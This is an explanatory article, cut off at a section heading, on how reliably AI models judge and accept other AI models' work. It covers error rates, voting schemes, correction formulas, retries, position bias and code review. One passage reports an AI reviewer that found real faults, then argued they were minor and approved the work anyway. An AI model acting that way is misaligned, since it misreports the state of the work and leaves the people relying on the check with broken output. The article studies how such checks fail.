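# AI models as reviewers of other AI models' work: how reliable their acceptance checks are

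## What does an acceptance check ask of an AI reviewer?

An acceptance check is a review that ends in a decision to accept or reject one piece of work. People have long checked each other's code and designs this way. Since about 2023, researchers and software teams have increasingly used AI models to check the work of other AI models. The worker model produces the work, and the AI reviewer, or judge, accepts or rejects it. The judge is a language model, or a multimodal model if it must also read images such as screenshots.

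Suppose a clinic wants a booking form on its website. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, builds the form and reports that it is finished and that visitors can pick a date and receive a confirmation. A second model must accept or reject the form before it goes live. The date picker works and the confirmation appears, but bookings are never saved to the clinic's database. If the reviewer accepts the form, the clinic will lose every appointment made through it.

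### The steps of a review

An acceptance check starts from the request, which is usually vague. "A booking form with confirmation" leaves open whether two patients may book the same slot and whether the form must work on a phone. Somebody has to decide these points before a reviewer can check the work against them.

The reviewer next receives the material to check, which may be the code, a screenshot, the running page, or only the agent's completion message. That message is part of the worker's account (what the worker says about its own work), whereas a database record is primary evidence (an observation of the work itself). Some reviewers also get the trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions, stated reasoning and screenshots. The reviewer then applies its criteria and returns a verdict.

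He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a literature review on model judges in software engineering, write the procedure as one function:

E(T, C, X, R) → (Y, explanation, feedback)

T is the type of evaluation (one item alone, two compared, or several ranked), C the criteria, X the item under review, and R an optional reference, such as a program known to be correct. Y is the result. The explanation and the feedback are optional. For the booking form, T is the evaluation of a single item and C is the list of things the form must do. R is usually missing because the clinic has no correct form to compare against. The definition puts no condition on X, so it covers both a judge that reads only the completion message and one that submits a test booking.

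In practice, a single prompt contains much of what the reviewer is asked to do. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that the prompt usually includes the criteria and a numerical scale or a binary verdict. They reprint an example in which Lubos and colleagues asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to judge software requirements. The prompt names and explains one quality, describes the project, and includes the requirement to be judged. The model must answer "yes" or "no", explain its answer, and provide an improved version of the requirement.

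Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a more elaborate check in a March 2026 engineering post about building whole applications without human intervention. Before each stage of the build, the worker and the reviewer agreed in writing on what "done" would mean and how to verify it. For one stage of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. The reviewer then operated the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser, and tested the interface, the server's responses and the state of the database. If the score on any grading criterion fell below its threshold, the whole stage failed and the worker received a written account of the faults.

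The first versions of this reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, found real faults, then argued that the faults were not serious and approved the work anyway. The engineer read the logs, looked for verdicts that differed from their own, and rewrote the reviewer's instructions over several rounds until the grading seemed reasonable. Some bugs in deeply nested features still got through. This is one engineer's account and contains no error rates, but it illustrates two separate abilities that an acceptance check needs: finding a fault, and treating the fault as a reason to reject the work.

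### Comparing, scoring and marking a rubric

A model can judge work in three ways. In a comparison, it sees the request and two outputs, then picks the better output or declares a tie. In scoring, it rates one output on a scale, such as 1 to 10. With a rubric, it marks each requirement on a written list as met or not met, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a result.

Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric for model outputs by four properties. The criteria are explicit, organized in a stated structure, and independent of one another, and a second assessor could reproduce the marking. Two reviewers are much more likely to agree on whether "After submission, the database holds a booking with the chosen date" is met than on whether "The form is easy to use" is, provided that they can see the database.

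When the evidence does not settle whether a criterion is met, neither a pass nor a fail is right, so some rubrics let the reviewer abstain. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) could mark a criterion as present in the submission, not present, or "Insufficient evidence to determine either way (use rarely)". The instruction to use the third option rarely pushes the judge towards a firm verdict, which suits an essay the judge can read in full much better than a screenshot of a booking form.

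Splitting the verdict into small decisions shows the worker exactly which requirement failed, but it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. *RubricEval* (2026) points out that errors on single requirements carry through into the total. How much they affect it depends on how the marks are combined. Suppose the booking form has ten requirements and fails only the one about the database. Averaging the marks gives it 90%, which looks like a pass, while a rule that requires all ten rejects it if the judge spots the failure.

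Because the strict rule requires a form to pass all ten requirements, a judge that looks accurate on single requirements can still be unreliable on the whole piece of work. If it marks each met requirement correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a flawless form passes all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The judge wrongly sends the other 40% of flawless forms back to the worker.

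Acceptance is harder than comparison because the judge has no second output to compare with. If a judge sees two booking forms and only one shows an error after submission, the difference points to the fault. With a single form, the judge has to supply the standard and keep it fixed from one piece of work to the next. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies the grading of mathematical solutions, similarly distinguishes ranking a pair, which serves to collect preferences, from scoring a single solution, which requires calibrated absolute judgments.

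Models have trouble rating a single response on its own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts with their responses. Ratings of the same response changed from run to run, and ratings clustered near the top of the scale. According to the paper, this happens because most responses seem strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

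GPT-5, a newer judge, showed a related weakness. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had it score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. It then compared the answers directly in 7,000 pairs. In 3,662 of these pairs, it had given both answers the same score, although the reference label (the verdict treated as correct) favoured one. Direct comparison produced a preference in 97.9% of these tied pairs and was 78.5% accurate on them. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that did not show up in its separate scores.

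Comparison still can't replace an acceptance check, because it will pick a winner even if both booking forms lose the booking. Its verdict can also depend on which output comes first, a problem that doesn't arise when a reviewer checks a single output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by swapping the order of two very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%.

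### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

To measure a reviewer, researchers need reference labels for the work it judged. These labels come from human experts or from a program that checks the result. For the booking form, the program is a script that submits a booking and looks for it in the database. Each verdict then falls into one of four cells. The table below shows invented counts for a reviewer that judged 100 forms.

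| Reference label | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good work (50 forms) | Correct acceptance: 45 | Wrong rejection: 5 |
| Bad work (50 forms) | False acceptance: 20 | Correct rejection: 30 |

Three rates follow from the table. Each has good work or bad work alone as its denominator.

| Rate | Calculation | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | accepted good work ÷ all good work | 45/50 = 90% | true positive rate (TPR) |
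| False acceptance rate | accepted bad work ÷ all bad work | 20/50 = 40% | false positive rate |
| Detection rate | rejected bad work ÷ all bad work | 30/50 = 60% | true negative rate (TNR) |

The detection rate is 1 minus the false acceptance rate, so a paper that reports one also gives the other. Either rate has to be read alongside the true acceptance rate, because a reviewer that rejects everything detects all bad work but is useless. Abstentions don't fit any of the four cells, so a study that permits them has to report them separately or state which verdict they count as.

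Many papers instead report simple agreement with the reference labels, which here is 75 verdicts out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the example, the reviewer accepts 65% of all forms and half of the forms are good, so chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Both agreement and kappa change with the share of bad work in the sample, even when the reviewer's rates stay the same.

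An experiment can look better or worse depending on which result is reported. Baltes and colleagues report that the Llama 2 judge of software requirements agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones, whereas He and colleagues, describing the same work more favourably, report that it identified most quality flaws. Both can be true, because a judge that flags nearly every requirement will catch most flaws and still disagree with the experts about the sound requirements.

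The same terms can also mean different things in different sources. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge feedback on students' programs. It treats valid output as the positive class, so its true negative rate is the detection rate. But it also uses "true positive" for a type of feedback, a comment that correctly identifies a problem in the student's code. In that sense, the term describes the worker model's output, not the judge's verdict. Bug-finding tools often treat the defect as the positive class, so a "false positive" is a false alarm about good code, the opposite of a false acceptance.

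Some papers report a false acceptance rate under another name. Zheng and colleagues give a "failure rate" for GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, and count a failure whenever the model called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 out of 20 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 out of 20 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and 3 out of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the answers. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the experiment shows how much a fixed standard can help.

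### From chat answers to code

That mathematics test was a side experiment in the 2023 study, which mainly examined preferences between chat answers. The study gave the use of models as judges its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Zheng and colleagues systematically examined model judges, which others had already tried. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human judges, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties included, along with verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places, the first-turn figures were 66% and 63%.

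GPT-4 did about as well when it scored each answer separately, but that result doesn't show that it could run an acceptance check. The researchers converted the scores into preferences before comparing them with the human votes, so only the order of the scores counted. A judge that gives a working form 8 and a broken one 7 ranks them correctly, but with a pass mark of 6 it accepts both.

Software researchers quickly adopted model judges because human evaluation is slow and good test suites take a lot of work to write. He et al. found one study of model judges in software engineering from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. Of these 42 studies, 27 covered generated code. By 2026 the practice had spread to agents and interfaces, as in Anthropic's reviewer that operates a browser. Research on reliability has moved more slowly. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) observes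 that most of it still concerns comparisons between two answers.

Many companies already have AI check AI-written code. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reported in November on a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders. The survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 completed it, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution. In an earlier survey, which LeadDev reported in April 2026, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% in 2025. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap between 28% and 47% does not measure growth.

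In the November survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it into the main codebase. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, which means few of them could estimate a reviewer's false acceptance rate from their own records.

The evidence from public code is more mixed. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, a developer or an agent proposes a change as a "pull request", which others can review. Selvanayagam (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, counted about 45,000 pull requests that one AI product wrote and another reviewed, or only 1.6% of the agent-written pull requests in the data. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at popular projects and included reviews by any agent. Of the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 58.77% were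 reviewed only by agents. But most agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, so those reviewed only by agents were about 23% of the total.

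## Why can a reviewer that usually agrees with people still pass most of the bad work?

If most of the work a reviewer sees is good, the reviewer can agree with people most of the time by accepting nearly everything. Its mistakes on bad work barely lower its overall agreement rate because there is so little bad work. Jain and colleagues measured how large this effect can be for model judges of feedback on students' programs.

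### Fourteen models judge feedback on student programs

The study used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Each of 14 language models corrected the programs and wrote comments to help the students find their mistakes. The same 14 models then judged all the comments, including their own. A judge saw the assignment, the student's program, one model's correction and comments, and the test results. It had to list the student's mistakes, compare the program with the correction and analyse each comment before calling it valid or invalid.

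Human experts labelled the comments of six worker models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. The labels for GPT-4 came from an earlier dataset, and labelling the other five models' comments took about 200 hours. A comment was invalid if its advice was wrong or if it referred to code that was not in the student's program. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (about 7.5%) were invalid.

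Most judges accepted more than 96% of the good comments, but most caught fewer than 25% of the bad ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of bad comments, 53.5%, but also accepted the smallest share of good ones, 83.8%. A model's rank in public votes on chat answers was a poor guide to how well it caught bad comments, since some highly ranked models caught few of them.

These rates come from one task, and the newest judges date from the first half of 2025, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for a current model or for a reviewer that checks a whole program or a web page. The sample of bad work is also small, at 453 invalid comments, and uneven, since GPT-4 wrote 123 of them. But any judge with a high true acceptance rate and a low detection rate will produce the same pattern.

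### What happens to 1,000 pieces of work

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 75 are bad. It accepts 96% of the good outputs and catches 25% of the bad ones, which is slightly better than most of the judges in the study.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 888 | 37 | 925 |
| Bad work | 56 | 19 | 75 |
| All work | 944 | 56 | 1,000 |

The reviewer agrees with people on 907 of the 1,000 outputs, or about 91%, yet it passes 56 of the 75 bad ones. Bad work made up 7.5% of the outputs before the review and makes up about 6% of those accepted.

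A reviewer that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time, which is better than the reviewer's 91%. The rejections are not much use either. Of the 56 rejected outputs, 37 are good, so work sent back to a worker model is more likely to be right than wrong.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates, only 35 bad outputs among the same 1,000 pass, but the reviewer also rejects 150 good ones, and its agreement with people falls to about 82%. Anyone choosing between the two reviewers by agreement would therefore pick the one that passes more bad work.

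*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from practice at Meta in which the more accurate of two judges missed more policy violations. The judges reviewed 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained a violation. Judge A caught 63, missed 20 and raised 133 false alarms, which gave it an accuracy of 85%. Judge B caught 47, missed 36 and raised 69 false alarms, which gave it an accuracy of 90%.

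The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the average of the true acceptance rate and the detection rate. This average does not depend on how much of the work is bad. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the first reviewer has a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, and one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates has 68.7%. If only 1% of the work were bad instead of 7.5%, the first reviewer's balanced accuracy would stay the same, but its kappa would fall from about 0.24 to about 0.08.

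Collot and colleagues wanted a measure for comparing how often different models misbehave. The drawback of using balanced accuracy for an acceptance check is that it gives equal weight to the rate of accepting good work and the rate of rejecting bad work. A clinic may gladly pay for several unnecessary repairs to avoid losing appointments through a broken booking form, so it needs to see the two rates separately.

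### Majority votes and vetoes

One possible remedy is to add more judges. Jain and colleagues combined the verdicts of all 14 models and measured how far the share of accepted comments was from the true share of valid ones. They report the largest error across the six worker models whose comments had human labels. The worst single judge was too strict by 17.6 percentage points. It accepted 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments, whereas people labelled 92.8% of them valid.

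In a majority vote, a comment needed eight of the 14 judges to accept it. The largest error fell only to 14.8 points, partly because the judges returned no usable verdict in 9.7% of cases. The researchers matched up misquoted comments and corrected nonstandard labels, which cut the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Even then the majority detected only 19.2% of bad comments, because a bad comment still passes when most of the judges miss its fault.

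The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, in which any four judges could reject a comment. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. The veto had a true acceptance rate of 95.5% and a detection rate of 30.9%, and it was much less affected by missing verdicts. They needed human labels to find that four judges worked best.

The veto's error is only 2.8 points, even though it accepts 69% of the bad comments, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. If 75 of 1,000 outputs are bad, the veto wrongly rejects about 42 good outputs and wrongly accepts about 52 bad ones. It therefore accepts 93.5% of the outputs, close to the 92.5% that are actually good. This makes it useful for estimating how good a worker model is on average, but of little help in deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

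Voting also can't catch faults that no judge detects. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), and only 2% were caught by all 14. If each judge had caught just 15% of the invalid comments and their mistakes had been independent, only about 10% would have gotten past all 14, so the judges evidently tended to miss the same comments.

### Correcting the share of accepted work

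If the reviewer's error rates are known, they can be used to estimate how much of the work is really good. The share of accepted work, P, has two parts: good work that the reviewer rightly accepts and bad work that it wrongly accepts. With g as the true share of good work,

P = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

TPR is the true acceptance rate and TNR is the detection rate. Collecting the terms with g gives

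P − (1 − TNR) = g × (TPR + TNR − 1)

and therefore

g = (P − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the example, the reviewer accepts 94.4% of the outputs. The formula gives (0.944 − 0.75) / 0.21, or 92.5% using the unrounded acceptance rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contains the same derivation.

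The correction is fragile because it divides by 0.21, which multiplies any error in P by almost five. If P is two points too high, at 96.4%, the estimate for g is 102%, which is impossible. An error in the true acceptance rate has a similar effect. If that rate is 96% but is measured as 94%, the estimate is again 102%.

Errors of this size are hard to avoid. Even if both of the reviewer's rates were known exactly, chance variation in a sample of 1,000 outputs would leave a 95% margin of about seven points on either side of g. People have to label some outputs to measure the rates, which adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper gives a margin of about 18 points. The corrected estimate would then be 92.5%, give or take 18 points, which is too imprecise to be much use.

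The correction magnifies errors much less when the judge is more accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to judgments by GPT-5.4, which had to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. The denominator was therefore 0.84, so the correction multiplied an error in P by only 1.2.

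The formula also assumes that the judge's rates are the same for every worker model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two judges and two worker models on exam questions in mathematics and biology. The denominator ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. In biology, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, it was 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B.

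This reversed the comparison of the two worker models. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts placed it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened this false deficit to 21.8 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. An alternative method, PPI++, uses human labels for each worker model separately and gives the judge less weight when the judge is weak. It correctly ranked Gemma 3 higher, but overestimated its lead at almost 14 points.

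Jain and colleagues built their own correction on the same equation. They wrote it for each pairing of 14 worker models with 14 judges, which gave 196 observations. From these they estimated the share of good comments for each worker and two rates for each judge, 42 unknowns in all. The fitting procedure penalised estimates that departed from the human labels, most heavily for the detection rates. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one worker model, the largest error was roughly the same as the minority veto's, and with labels for five it fell to 1.2 points on the sixth.

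That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because five of the six worker models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Like the simple formula, the method assumes that a judge's rates are constant across worker models, which Fiedler's biology results contradict. Corrections of this kind also can't identify which outputs are bad. In the example, the clinic or software team would learn that 7.5% of the work is bad, but the 56 bad outputs would remain among the accepted ones.

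### What retries do

Many systems send rejected work back to the worker model for another attempt, which gives bad work more chances to pass. Suppose a task is too hard for the worker, so every attempt is bad, and the reviewer has a detection rate of 90%, far above that of any judge in the student-feedback study. The probability that it rejects ten independent attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that it accepts at least one. With a detection rate of 25%, the chance of accepting at least one is 98% after three attempts.

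If the worker sometimes succeeds, retries help, but only up to a limit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for this. Let p be the probability that an attempt is good. In a single attempt, the reviewer accepts good work with probability a = p × TPR and bad work with probability b = (1 − p) × (1 − TNR). If the system keeps the first accepted attempt out of at most N, the probability that it ends up with good work is

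a / (a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ᴺ)

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the result approaches a / (a + b), which is the share of accepted work that is good. The table below shows the effect for a worker that succeeds in 30% of attempts and a reviewer whose rates are both 90%.

| Attempts allowed | Ends with good work | Ends with bad work | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
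| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% |

Retries nearly triple the chance of getting good work, but they also triple the chance of accepting bad work. On harder tasks, a larger share of the accepted work is bad. If the worker succeeds in only 5% of attempts, about two thirds of what this reviewer accepts will be bad, however many attempts the system allows.

Research on this limit began with software tests and later turned to model judges. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry short programming tasks until a solution passed the standard tests, then checked the accepted solutions with a larger set of hidden tests. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers penalized each accepted bug, the best number of attempts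 was often below ten. If the penalty for a bug exceeded the reward for a correct solution, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all.

The calculation with ten attempts assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. If all ten attempts contain the same fault and the reviewer treats it the same way each time, the chance of acceptance stays at 10%. In real systems, the chance is probably between 10% and 65%, depending on how much the attempts differ.

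Iyengar also found strong dependence between judges. Of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, a third were each accepted by at least six of the eight model judges that checked them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The overall success rate hardly changed. On difficult science questions, however, taking the majority of nine verdicts reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the success rate rose by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of attempts. The paper dates from October 2026 but reuses verdicts that others released in 2025 on answers by Llama 3.1 70B, so it does not measure current judges.

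A better worker model can also make a fixed check less reliable. On one set of programming tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, which produced fewer wrong solutions. Anyone who measures a reviewer's false acceptance rate on one worker model should therefore measure it again after switching to another.

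A reviewer can even make results worse when the agent gets only one attempt. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, an agent's single attempt was correct in 32.5% of cases. When a model judge rejected every repair it rated below 0.5, the share of tasks that ended with an accepted, correct repair fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again.

### Agreement, consistency and bias

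People sometimes test a reviewer by giving it the same work several times and checking whether the verdict changes. A reviewer that accepts everything would pass this test, so a consistent reviewer may still be consistently wrong.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured consistency separately from agreement with human labels and from bias, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. In March and April 2026, they tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of answers from three existing test sets: MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chat questions; JudgeBench, which has 350 items labeled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs with a preferred and a rejected answer.

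Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency, the highest of the judges that took the repeat test. It also had the strongest position bias. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency and had a smaller but still large bias, choosing one position about 62% of the time. A reviewer can also score well on repeat tests while making other systematic errors, including when it sees only a single output.

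On MT-Bench, raw agreement again looked better than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human labels in 84.9% of cases but had a kappa of only 0.51, and all 21 judges showed a gap of at least 33 points. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, seems to explain only part of this gap. At their estimate of about one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so ties probably account for much of the gap.

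The judges' ranking also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, which tests whether judges pick the answer people prefer, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. A good result on preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise an error.

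Newer models did much better on JudgeBench. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.31, while GPT-5.4 had 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.88, even though the researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4. At least some of this progress probably carries over to acceptance checks. But these judges always saw a correct answer next to a wrong one, so the results don't show how often a judge would accept a wrong answer shown alone.

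## How well do models judge code by reading it?

The simplest AI code reviewer reads a task description and a program without running the code. It must work out what the description requires, predict what the program will do, and look for an input on which the two differ. Some reviewers can also run the code, but then a team must set up an environment where unknown programs can run safely.

Suppose the clinic's booking form needs a function that decides whether two appointments overlap. One patient may start at 10:30 if the previous one finishes at 10:30, so the correct condition is `start_a < end_b and start_b < end_a`. The worker model writes `<=` instead of `<` in both comparisons. The function gives the right answer for almost every pair of appointments. A judge has to consider back-to-back appointments to find the fault by reading, work out that the function returns `true` for them,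 and infer from the description that it should return `false`.

Running the function on 10:00–10:30 and 10:30–11:00 shows that it returns "true", so nobody has to predict the result. But someone has to think of that input and know the right answer. A test suite that only compares 10:00–10:30 with 10:15–10:45 will pass the faulty function.

Test suites often have gaps that let wrong code pass. *Who Judges the Judge* (2023) examined 541,552 solutions to 939 problems on a platform that checks submitted programs with fixed tests. All the solutions had passed those tests, yet 43.4% of the problems had at least one wrong solution among them. The share of solutions that were wrong may be far smaller. Several of the experiments below also use tests to label code as correct or incorrect, so some of the code they label correct may contain faults.

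### Choosing between two solutions

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers started with 1,055 programming-contest problems and had strong models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt each one several times. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for the problem. For each pair, the researchers drew one correct and one incorrect solution at random, and they dropped problems that had only one kind.

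The code-repair pairs came from the failed solutions. A model received the faulty code with its error message and tried to fix it, and each pair contained one successful repair and one failed one. For the unit tests, a model received a problem and an input and had to predict the output. A test counted as good if the prediction was right and bad if it was wrong.

General-purpose judges were prompted to solve the problem themselves and then choose the better answer, with no ties allowed. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Guessing would give 50%.

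| Judge | Long reasoning before the verdict | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught 70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% |

Reasoning at length before answering made more difference than size or special training. Qwen3 8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, beat Self-Taught 70B, a larger model that Meta had trained as a judge. Judging unit tests was the hardest task for most judges, probably because there is no code to examine. The judge sees the problem and two input-output pairs, and has to work out the right outputs itself.

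Judges did badly on the hard pairs, partly because the researchers classed pairs as hard when few of the strongest judges got them right. But weaker judges, which probably played no part in the classification, also did worse than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct solution in 44% of the hard code-generation pairs. Many different models apparently choose the same wrong solutions.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed accuracy by up to 14 points, so something other than correctness must have influenced the verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second answer in all three tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by order. In the version published in July 2026, Jiang and colleagues add that renamed variables and misleading comments also made the verdicts unstable.

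Judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. In one comparison, all twelve judges were least accurate on solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of three worker models. Their accuracy averaged 62% on its solutions and 79% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Gemini probably failed mainly on difficult problems, which would explain part of the gap. Iyengar found a similar pattern with software tests.

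The judge always knew that one of the two answers was better, so these figures are not acceptance rates. Jiang and colleagues also had ten open models score each solution separately from 1 to 5. Depending on the judge, the correct and incorrect programs got the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs. Two programs with the same score both pass or both fail, wherever the pass mark is set. QwQ 32B gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs and the lower score in 7%, and the rest tied.

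A standard model from the psychology of perception shows why a single verdict is harder even without ties. Suppose the judge forms an impression of each program's quality. Impressions of correct programs are higher by d on average, and random noise with a standard deviation of 1 affects every impression. Let Φ(x) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Then

accuracy in choosing between two = Φ(d/√2)

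best balanced accuracy on one program = Φ(d/2)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82% accuracy in judging code generation corresponds to a d of about 1.29, which implies 74% accuracy on single programs. With equal error rates, such a judge would accept 26% of the bad programs and reject 26% of the good ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the judge uses the same optimal acceptance threshold on every task.

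### Repeated runs and small changes to the prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the same pairs to test how consistent judges' verdicts are. They tested two small open models and a GPT model whose version they do not name. Each model judged each pair twice, with the same prompt and settings, in separate sessions. The table shows how often the second verdict differed from the first.

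| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (version not named) | 15% | 7% | 30% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16% | 9% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 41% | 34% | 50% |

Qwen2.5 Coder's verdicts on unit tests were no more repeatable than coin flips. Qwen3 4B looks much more consistent, but it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases overall. In many of the others, it began solving the programming problem instead of judging the answers, or kept writing until it ran out of space.

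GPT's verdicts are steadier, but a second run may not catch its mistakes. It chose correctly in 80% of the code-generation pairs when the correct solution came first. If its mistakes were random and equally likely on every pair, two runs would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. They agreed in 85%, so many mistakes must recur. On unit tests, the runs agreed in 70% of cases, close to the 65% expected from random mistakes, so a second run would catch more of the mistakes there.

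The researchers then added a short note to the prompt about the two answers, leaving the code unchanged. One note described the first answer as having "a confident, constructive tone" and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative. With this note, Qwen2.5 Coder's accuracy on code generation rose from 61% to 93% when the first answer was correct, and fell from 44% to 8% when the second was correct. The model chose the praised answer more than 90% of the time, whether or not its code was correct. Agreement between the model's verdicts on different runs also rose, from 59% to 86%.

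GPT was less extreme, but the notes still affected its verdicts. A note that the first answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" cut its accuracy on unit tests from 77% to 61%, so at least 16% of its verdicts must have changed. A note that the first answer was a refined revision raised its accuracy on code generation from 80% to 89%. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT's response to the notes only with the correct answer first, so this increase isn't evidence of better judgment. The same note would probably have lowered accuracy if it had been attached to the wrong answer.

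### Accepting or rejecting one program

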